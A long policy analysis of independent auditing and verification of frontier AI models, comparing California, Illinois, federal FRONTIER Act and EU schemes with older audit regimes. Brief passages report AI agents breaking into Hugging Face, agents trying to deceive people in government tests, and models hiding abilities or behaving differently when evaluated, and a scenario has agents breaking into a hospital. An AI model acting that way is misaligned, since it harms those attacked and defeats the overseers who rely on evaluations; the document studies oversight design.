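Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), an auditor can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as an IVO. The auditor must show that it has the technical staff to assess AI risks, explain the tests it plans to use, and remain free of control by the companies it assesses. The agency must set procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

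The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The EU has the same rule for auditors of online platforms. Neither rule stops a dissatisfied client from hiring someone else the next year.

No developer has to use an IVO, and the law offers only a weak incentive to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may therefore go easier on audited companies, but notes that the meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt the company, for instance if the auditor had warned of the fault that caused the harm.

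Fathom sponsored SB 813. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. The final law has no such commission. The agency must identify criteria for choosing IVOs, but it does not have to say how safe an AI model should be. California has therefore omitted the first step in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which the government sets the outcome.

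AB 1405 is compulsory, but for auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. Mondaq describes the main rules on independence:

- Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
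- They may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held an important role at the company in the area under audit.

Auditors must also keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years, which would help an investigator find out what an auditor had known. Auditors who break the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the state's attorney general.

The law defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test that only checks whether a model can hack a bank may fall outside that definition. If so, some of the evaluators who know the most about AI models would not have to register.

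On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to move faster. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The date for opening the auditors' register is less certain, because Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order did not make audits compulsory, and doing so would need a new law.

### Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors

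An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the company followed its own safety framework. California and New York already required developers to publish such frameworks, but Illinois was the first state to require an outsider to check compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

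The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and be competent, which includes having experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. There is no licence or register for auditors, and no public body inspects them the way the PCAOB inspects the auditors of company accounts.

James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written standard but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators understand the models but mostly run tests, and many do research with the companies they would have to audit. Rules that created such a profession would benefit the Malackowskis' company, but accounting firms' reluctance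 to judge algorithms in the EU's platform audits supports the Malackowskis' argument.

However, they overstate the Illinois law when they suggest that it forbids research relationships. According to their own summary, it forbids shared financial interests, and it is less clear whether that covers a non-profit that accepts free computing from a developer.

The two states' laws could work together. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois might choose an auditor that California has approved, because the approval would be some evidence of competence. But the developer could also pick a cheaper auditor that no state had examined.

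### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine a duty to be checked with a licence for the checker. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places heavier duties on larger companies:

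| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO | No | Yes |

The two kinds of check apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A developer that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would therefore escape both. This is a serious gap, because a model can do harm before anyone can buy it. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

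The yearly audit is a compliance review, while the IVO's assessment is an adequacy review. For example, a company's framework might promise to ask every new model 50 questions about making biological weapons and to withhold any model that answers more than 45 correctly. The compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test and followed the rule. The IVO also asks whether 50 questions are enough, whether 45 is a sensible limit, and whether the company has missed other dangers.

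The bill requires a licensed checker only for the adequacy assessment. For the compliance audit, it uses nearly the same test of competence as Illinois. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs to carry out adequacy assessments, after examining their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

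That exception protects honest verifiers whose clients ignore them. It also gives every verifier a reason to list every problem it can think of, and the important warnings could get lost among the trivial ones.

IVOs would have a legal right to see unredacted records and question staff, which no evaluator has in the United States today. They would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have an unwelcome finding removed first. Their assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally. By contrast, a review under the American AI Security Act, the rival bill that relies on the NSA, would take place shortly before release.

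### What counts as safe enough

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a standard, but it is very difficult to apply. A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

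A model might be expected to bring $40 billion in benefits, while the worst accident it could cause would do $10 trillion of damage. One IVO puts the chance of that accident at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and approves the developer's precautions. Another puts it at 1 in 200, for an expected loss of $50 billion, and finds them inadequate. Both verifiers could be competent and honest, because nobody can reliably measure such a probability, but the developer chooses its verifier and can hire the one that approves.

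The standard also lets private verifiers make some of the value judgments that Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to elected governments. How much benefit justifies a small chance of mass death is a political question. The bill leaves officials to write the minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could use these to narrow the IVOs' discretion.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by an author from Fathom, compares independent verification to a crash test. The comparison fits some model tests, but a crash test measures what happens to a car in a collision that engineers can repeat at will. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would also have to judge a company's management, its monitoring, and dangers that have never occurred.

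### From a bad report to a shutdown

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless the law also provides other tools. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of these tools. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on preliminary evidence or 90 days after a full written finding, and could renew the 90-day order only with a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court.

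This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. If the Act had been in force in June, the Commerce Department could not have cited an imminent catastrophe to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market through export controls. The rule would therefore address part of the Center for American Progress's complaint about licensing without a law.

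The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in this field. It targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would block much of what California is now considering. Laws that protect children or regulate how businesses use AI would remain in force.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The company had not backed a federal requirement of this kind before. Bogen's organisation has warned of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that established companies can afford to follow but new rivals cannot. The high thresholds reduce that danger for small companies, at least at first.

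Assessments might not start until about 18 months after the bill became law. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first licence went to one with room for a client. The 18-month estimate assumes that officials used all 180 days and issued that licence the day they finished the rules. If no suitable verifier applied, the duty to hire one would never begin. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many rules and reviews that the new Under Secretary would be responsible for.

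LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Like the American AI Security Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Europe's notified bodies for AI

The EU's AI Act already provides for state-approved private checkers, called notified bodies. They will assess some "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is used for. The AI Office, rather than private checkers, is responsible for the most capable general-purpose models.

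Only some companies that make high-risk AI will need a notified body. Makers of software for hiring, exams or credit decisions can assess their own products. A notified body is required mainly in two situations. The first is when AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs a notified body's certificate anyway. The second is when the maker of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, has not fully applied the EU's official technical standards. If police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority does the notified body's job.

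These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. With the extra time, Europe may avoid queues like those that followed its stricter rules for medical devices, if enough notified bodies qualify before the AI rules apply. Until the rules apply, there will be little evidence of how well private certification works for AI.

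### California's plan for compulsory verification

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts, including Hadfield, and the governor released its recommendations on 18 November. The recommendations are much closer than SB 813 to the scheme Hadfield and Clark proposed.

The state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training and development and after release, according to the California governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these verifiers would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings.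 A company could still keep trade secrets from its competitors, but state officials could check the verifier's reasoning. Nobody routinely does this for METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

CalMatters reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. Under the recommendations, California would also consider having officials assign IVOs to developers. METR's Rif Saurous gave a reason for this at a California Senate hearing in October, describing "soft pressure" on evaluators to stay on good terms with the companies so they would be invited back.

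The plan treats outside oversight as compulsory but assigning verifiers to developers as only something to consider. If legislators required oversight without assigning verifiers, every large developer would have to buy an assessment but could pick its verifier, as in the credit rating market before 2008.

Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their verifiers, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and others. The surcharge would make thorough audits slightly more expensive and would not pay for re-checks of the verifiers' work.

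Much of the plan goes beyond verification. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a model posed an imminent threat and its developer had not acted, and could limit how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. The deadline for reporting serious incidents would fall from 15 days to two. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that companies would have to prove that they comply, so a verifier would not have to prove a violation. A court could stop a company's further development until it proved compliance.

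None of this is law, and the legislature has not acted on the recommendations because it does not return to Sacramento until 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for the plan, notes that Becerra has also welcomed independent verification. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately. Democrats have that many seats, but they would need almost all their members to agree. The governor could also call a special session, where a bill needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

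The main schemes differ most in whether anyone has to be checked and in who picks the checker:

| Scheme | Status | Must developers be checked? | Who may check? | Who picks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | No | Registered auditors from 2029; IVO status optional | Developer |
| Illinois | Law, audits from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Any competent auditor without a financial tie | Developer |
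| FRONTIER Act, adequacy | Bill | Yes, the very largest | Federally licensed IVOs | Developer |
| EU notified bodies | Law, delayed | Some high-risk systems | Bodies authorised by member states | Usually the maker |
| California's November plan | Proposal | Yes | State-licensed IVOs | Possibly officials |

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl expects a market of verifiers to reward speed and low cost instead of safety. Developers want quick, cheap approval and can leave a strict verifier for another, so each verifier will do the least that the government accepts. Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which would not face any penalty for years.

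Customers often correct this problem in other markets. Someone who buys a building wants it to have passed a strict fire inspection, because they will be inside it. Scholl doubts that buyers of AI will be as demanding, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Some buyers may even prefer a developer that spends less on compliance and more on new features.

Scholl also rejects the hope that verifiers will keep the facts separate from politics, an advantage suggested by Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman. Scholl points out that vaccines are safe but have still been attacked politically.

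Fathom's main answer to leniency is the threat of revoking a verifier's licence. This is a heavier punishment than most fines, because the verifier would lose all its clients at once. But the threat works only if somebody discovers the bad work, and a careless verifier could go many years without a catastrophe that exposes it. Officials must also be willing to revoke a licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. Wiblin, who wants compulsory checks, concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth. If there were only three licensed verifiers, revoking one licence would leave two to do all the checks.

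Critics of regulation also worry about a shortage of verifiers. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, argues that a few busy verifiers could delay new companies for months and reject them without giving reasons. It wants verifiers to explain their decisions in writing and publish their waiting times. It also suggests letting developers take valid evidence from one verifier to another, so that they can leave a bad one without repeating a year's work. This would also make it easier to leave a strict verifier, so developers who switch could be required to show the new verifier everything the last one found, much as European device makers must disclose earlier refusals.

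The most complete reply to Scholl is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers, and pay them from industry fees. Because the body would assign the work, auditors could be strict without losing clients. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest after a reform that introduced assignment and central payment, although the reform also included re-checks of their work.

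Scholl replies that assigning verifiers at random also destroys the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. That is a real drawback, but assignment does not have to end all competition. A clearinghouse could give more work to verifiers that found problems others had missed, and could pay for research into new tests. Verifiers would then compete to impress the clearinghouse instead of the developers. This would improve their work only if the clearinghouse could recognise better work, so this version also needs a public body with considerable technical skill. Private verifiers were partly meant to make up for the lack of such a body.

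Garcia and Siegel Singh think such a body could still be useful when federal agencies are losing their independence. They cite *Trump v. Slaughter*, the ruling that lets presidents dismiss the heads of many agencies, as a reason for Congress to define how agencies should supervise private checkers. But a president who controlled the clearinghouse might influence who was accredited and which company got the strictest auditor. Assigning auditors at random would make it harder to favour particular companies in this way.

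The proposed fees are optional. A developer that expected a bad audit result could therefore stay out of the clearinghouse, unless a law like the one in Illinois required an audit and accepted only auditors the clearinghouse had assigned.

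## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not

The table compares nine older cases on the seven questions about who controls a check. It shows current arrangements, except for Gujarat, where it shows those used in the trial.

| Case | Who writes the standard? | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who collects the evidence? | Who judges it? | Who sees the findings? | Who checks the checker? |
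|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, EU | EU lawmakers | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and notified body | Notified body | Manufacturer and authorities | Member states and EU experts |
| Aircraft, US | FAA | Manufacturer, with FAA approval | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Mostly the manufacturer's representatives | Manufacturer and FAA | FAA |
| Company accounts, US | PCAOB, for audits | Company's directors | Company | Auditor, from company records | Auditor | Public sees the opinion | PCAOB |
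| Credit ratings, US | Each agency | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Agency, partly from issuer's data | Agency | Public | SEC |
| Nuclear plants, US | NRC | NRC | Plants, through compulsory fees | NRC and plant | NRC | Public, except security details | Inspector general and Congress |
| Factory pollution, Gujarat | Government | Researchers, by lottery | Central fund | Auditor | Pollution board | Factory and board | Engineers who re-check a fifth of readings |
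| Accredited hospitals, US | Government and accreditor | Hospital | Hospital | Accreditor | Accreditor | Hospital and government | State teams that re-inspect a sample |
| Most buildings, England | Government | Developer | Developer | Inspector | Inspector | Developer and council | Building Safety Regulator |
| Largest online platforms, EU | EU lawmakers; platforms define many terms | Platform | Platform | Auditor, from platform's data | Auditor, then Commission | Public | Nobody routinely |

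The checked company picks its own checker in seven of the nine cases. Some of those schemes work fairly well, so the last column is a better guide to success than who picks the checker. Private checking worked best where a competent outsider supervised it or repeated part of the work. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings than those it could not, and Gujarat's auditors stopped most of their false reporting in a trial that included re-checks. Patients at accredited hospitals, some of which state teams re-inspect, die no more often than patients elsewhere.

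Private checking did worst where supervision was weak. Regulators hardly supervised the credit rating agencies before 2008, and Gujarat's pollution board barely looked at the reports it received under the old system. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was badly understaffed.

Public oversight failed for other reasons. Inspectors at Davis-Besse did not understand the signs of corrosion they saw, BaFin waited instead of taking over the examination of Wirecard, and Japan's nuclear regulator answered to a ministry that promoted the industry. None of these regulators competed for clients, so removing commercial pressure does not by itself make a checker competent or willing to act.

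Nine cases are a small and lopsided sample. Courts and public inquiries produce detailed records of failures, while a sound audit leaves little trace.

### A rule for dividing the work

Stein and colleagues based their rule on nine regimes of their own, eight American and one European. Some match the cases above, such as aircraft and company accounts. Others do not, such as radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. A government that follows the rule takes each planned check through three steps:

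1. It judges how critical the check is. A check is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, verification is costly, or the auditor will see sensitive information.
2. It asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the check efficiently, or could build them. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits to do and no secrets to protect.
3. It picks the checker that fits. A critical check goes to a public body or to specialists whom that body appoints. A company may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

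For AI, this means public bodies should participate directly in tests that concern severe risks, such as weapons, and require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision can check a company's governance, most of its security, and its model's answers to standard questions.

To derive the rule, Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, four of which make up criticality. They used rough substitutes for things they could not measure, such as using salaries to estimate how rare a skill is. Radio devices averaged 1.4, aviation 2.4 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.7. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with high scores.

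This pattern describes who audits but doesn't show whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that a regime is effective if the auditor's qualities suit the risks. That assumption can mislead, as it does for credit ratings, which scored "low" for harm to outsiders because the proxy was a technical failure at a large retail bank. A government using that score before 2008 would have seen little reason to worry about private rating agencies.

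AI's score could be anywhere from 1.7, just above accounting, to 2.9, above nuclear cybersecurity. Nobody can use the rule to decide who should check AI without first judging how dangerous AI is, which is partly what the checks are meant to find out.

Events since 2024 have pushed AI towards the top of that range. The scores for harm came from the British government's register of national risks, which did not yet list advanced AI. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and others in British government tests tried to deceive real people. Verification has also become harder, since the Hugging Face investigators had far more records than they could read.

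The paper's assumptions about outside checkers have held up less well. The paper expected public bodies to be able to insist on access, but Anthropic released one new model without letting the British institute test it first. The paper also assumed that an auditor chosen by a company would be paid by that company, but Anthropic chose METR, which is funded by donors and now works inside the company.

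### Hundreds of public employees

Stein and colleagues estimate that the public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of employees to audit AI. They reached this figure in two ways. One was to compare the number of public auditors in other industries with those industries' revenue, and to scale the result to the $25 billion American market for generative AI in 2024. For aviation, the calculation is

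1,822 employees ÷ $63 billion ≈ 29 per billion, and 29 × 25 ≈ 720 employees.

They give ranges of 600 to 900 for aviation, 100 to 200 for medical devices and 1,250 to 2,000 for nuclear cybersecurity, but fewer than 30 for accounting, where private firms do the audits.

The accounting figure greatly understates how many people supervision takes. It counts two SEC employees and leaves out the PCAOB, which has more than 800. Including the PCAOB would raise the figure to about 140. A government that leaves audits to private firms still needs a sizeable body to supervise those firms.

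The other method was to ask 11 people who worked on AI audits how much labour each check would need if the risks were high. The four most demanding kinds of test would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. For ten new models a year, that comes to

10 × 4 × (10 to 100) = 400 to 4,000 months of work, or about 33 to 333 full-time employees.

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, which is already within this range. Both estimates are rough. The first also grows with the industry's revenue, although a developer that doubles its sales may not release twice as many models.

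### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues would leave nearly all the auditing to private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt governments can keep up with the technology and want to avoid giving any single institution too much power over AI. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors' work and could pay its staff more than a government agency could. Several governments could share the right to appoint its board, so that no single country controlled it.

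The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. At each higher level, the auditor accepts less of what the company says without checking it.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks; black-box tests and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | One evaluation organisation | $300,000 to $600,000 |
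| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisation, with specialists if needed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full view of every model and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion | Several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay | Several million dollars a year |
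| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in the conclusion rather than safety. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a company's precautions are poor.

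Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began quickly. METR's placement at Anthropic already goes beyond AAL-2 in some respects, since METR's staff have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic withholds its models' architecture and no oversight body receives METR's unredacted findings.

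### Where the two proposals disagree

Both proposals use private auditors for security and governance, and both want a public authority to hold them to account. Even Brundage and colleagues expect governments to take part in AAL-4 audits, which might one day verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

The main disagreement is over who should inspect a model for dangerous abilities. Stein and colleagues would give this work to a public body or its appointed specialists, because the findings are sensitive and independence matters most when a mistake could hurt many people. Brundage and colleagues would let accredited private auditors do it at every level below AAL-4.

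Recent evidence partly supports each side. The British institute has recruited strong specialists on public-sector salaries, so governments don't necessarily lack expertise. But the EU's AI Office gained the power to evaluate models before it had finished building its own test environments. The American government has also restricted models without publishing its standard, which supports the worry about concentrated power.

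They also disagree about whether to divide an audit among several bodies. Stein and colleagues would assign each part of the work to the body that suits it. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to be responsible for assessing the whole company, because separate checks can each be correct and still miss the main danger. For example, a tester might clear the public version of a model while the company uses a riskier version internally. If a government tested for weapons-related abilities and a private firm checked everything else, somebody would still have to combine the results.

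A third view comes from a Redwood Research employee who posts as Buck on the forum LessWrong. He distinguishes producing facts, for example by trying to break into a company's computers, from judging what all the facts mean. These tasks need different skills, and he sees little reason for one organisation to do both. He criticises Brundage and colleagues for treating the two tasks as one activity. His distinction suggests a workable compromise, where a government laboratory runs secret tests and reports the results to a separate assessor, who judges the company as a whole.

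### Assigning auditors centrally

The reform in Gujarat included central assignment, which removes an auditor's main reason to please a client. That reason would be unusually strong in AI because there are so few developers. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. Suppose that an auditor worked for all six companies that signed the White House Accord and for nobody else. It would earn on average

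1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17 per cent

of its fees from each. It would exceed the limit even if it had the whole market.

Assigning auditors by lottery would be less useful for AI than it was in Gujarat, where researchers could compare auditors' readings across hundreds of factories. With six developers and a handful of auditors, officials could not easily tell a lenient auditor from one that happened to draw a careful developer. They would do better to choose auditors for their expertise and appoint them for several years.

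The Accord's signatories are moving in the opposite direction. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that at a meeting in early December, each agreed to hire its own external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

### Inspecting the auditors

Some AI tests are easier to repeat than a pollution reading. If a developer keeps an exact copy of a model and its settings, a second evaluator can run the same test months later and compare the results. An AI equivalent of the PCAOB could therefore re-check black-box tests quite cheaply. Interviews are harder to repeat, so its inspectors would also need the auditor's unredacted notes.

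The inspectors would need a standard to judge those notes against, and most AI audits don't have one yet. The Accord's timetable makes this worse. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they are due to hire the auditors who will assess those controls. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the Accord names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalties.

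Rapid releases can also make an audit out of date, because a developer can connect a model to a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model itself. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS went out of date in much the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically after any material change, but there is no agreement yet on what counts as material for an AI system.

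Inspecting auditors' work matters more in AI than in other regulated industries because the first visible sign of a careless audit could be a catastrophe. Inspectors therefore have to find careless audits before they lead to harm.

### Working inside the company

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, including training records and internal versions that outsiders never see. Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information, but outside examiners of AI often had none.

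Unlike most products, an AI model may also perform worse or more cautiously when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites research in which people prompted or trained models to hide particular abilities or to reach a chosen score.

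Unannounced visits, the remedy for the PIP breast implant fraud, would do little against this problem, because the model may behave differently when tested even if the company is honest. An evaluator needs to compare test results with the model's internal workings and with records of its ordinary use. The need for this access is a strong reason to place resident inspectors inside AI companies, as the nuclear industry does at its plants. Resident inspectors also suit rapid releases, because they can start examining the next model during training.

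Only part of the nuclear model carries over to AI. NRC inspectors have a legal right to be on site and a scale for grading problems, and evaluators inside AI companies have neither. Rotating evaluators would also be difficult because few people are qualified, and many of them own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let that company's recent employees do narrow technical tasks.

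If a company still withholds records, financial auditors can draw an unfavourable conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same when the company has no good reason. But Buck points out that when the ratings project AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind employees found the ratings less credible. A fair report would separate what the auditor found from what the company refused to show.

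### Legal force and the limits of delegation

A legal right of access would mean evaluators no longer depend on invitations, but a law that relies on lawsuits and fines would work badly in AI. French courts took about ten years to settle who was liable in the PIP case, and a developer would replace its model many times in that period. Regulators also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, as they can a hip implant. The most useful power is therefore to stop a release or an internal use before harm occurs, with a quick route of appeal.

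Aviation's rule on delegation needs more adjustment. Since the 737 MAX crashes, Congress has limited what the FAA may delegate on critical or novel features, but nearly everything in AI is novel. A regulator that copied the rule literally would have to do most of the testing itself, and it does not have the staff for that.

A narrower rule would reserve a check for the public body if a mistake in it could cause irreversible harm and the public body could not detect the mistake from a private checker's report. Tests for weapons-related abilities meet both conditions if the danger depends on secret knowledge. Most security audits do not, because a second team can repeat the attempted break-in.

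Evaluators of AI can also hand analysis to a model, a kind of delegation that older industries never had. The Hugging Face investigators did this with one of OpenAI's own models. It would be sensible to require a person, or a model from another developer, to check a sample of the model's work.

### One model and five checks

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new frontier model in 30 days, and each proposal is in force in a different country. Stein and colleagues do not discuss incident investigations separately, so the last row applies their rule to one.

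| Check | Stein and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Private auditor under public supervision; public body for the most sensitive parts | Private security specialists, reporting to the lead auditor |
| Compliance with the safety framework | Private auditor under public supervision | Private lead auditor |
| Black-box tests | Private evaluator for standard tests | Private evaluator |
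| White-box tests for weapons-related abilities | Public body or specialists it appoints | Accredited private specialists; government involvement probably only at AAL-4 |
| Investigation of a later incident | Public body or specialists it appoints | Private auditor, in a review triggered by the incident |

For the first three checks, the proposals differ mainly in who coordinates the work. The experts Stein and colleagues consulted thought that standard black-box tests would take one to three people a week. A security audit would take two to five people about a month. Documenting how a company manages risk and quality would take a few people up to eight weeks. The documentation would not fit into the 30 days, so the auditor should start it well before the model is ready.

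The weapons tests are harder to staff. Testing one model would take 10 to 100 people for a month, which a public body the size of the British institute could probably manage. If four developers finished models at the same time, the body would need 40 to 400 people. Ten models spread evenly over a year would need only about 8 to 83 full-time employees. The case for public testing therefore depends heavily on whether the government can space out releases or borrow qualified people at busy times.

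Secrecy may be less of an obstacle to private testing than it seems. Private organisations can rarely work with classified material at scale, but Thurnherr and colleagues argue that much of the work of designing biological tests needs no security clearance. For example, a tester can learn a lot by checking whether the model helps a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure. The public body could write and judge the few questions that depend on secrets, and appoint private specialists to do the rest. This arrangement satisfies Stein and colleagues' rule and uses the private expertise that Brundage and colleagues want. Both the public body and the specialists would have to keep their questions from the developer, or the next model might learn the answers in training.

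Now suppose that two months after the release, agents running on the model break into a hospital's computers. The investigators will need sensitive records from the developer and the hospital, the cause will be uncertain, and finding it will be expensive. Under the rule of Stein and colleagues, these conditions favor a public investigator. Brundage and colleagues would have an auditor review what happened, but if the same auditor examined the safeguards before release, it may have to report its own mistake.

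Aviation avoids this conflict by giving the two jobs to separate agencies. The FAA approves aircraft, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board has also analysed crashes of self-driving cars, as Raji and colleagues mention. An equivalent for AI would need the legal power to preserve a developer's records on the day of an incident, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked.
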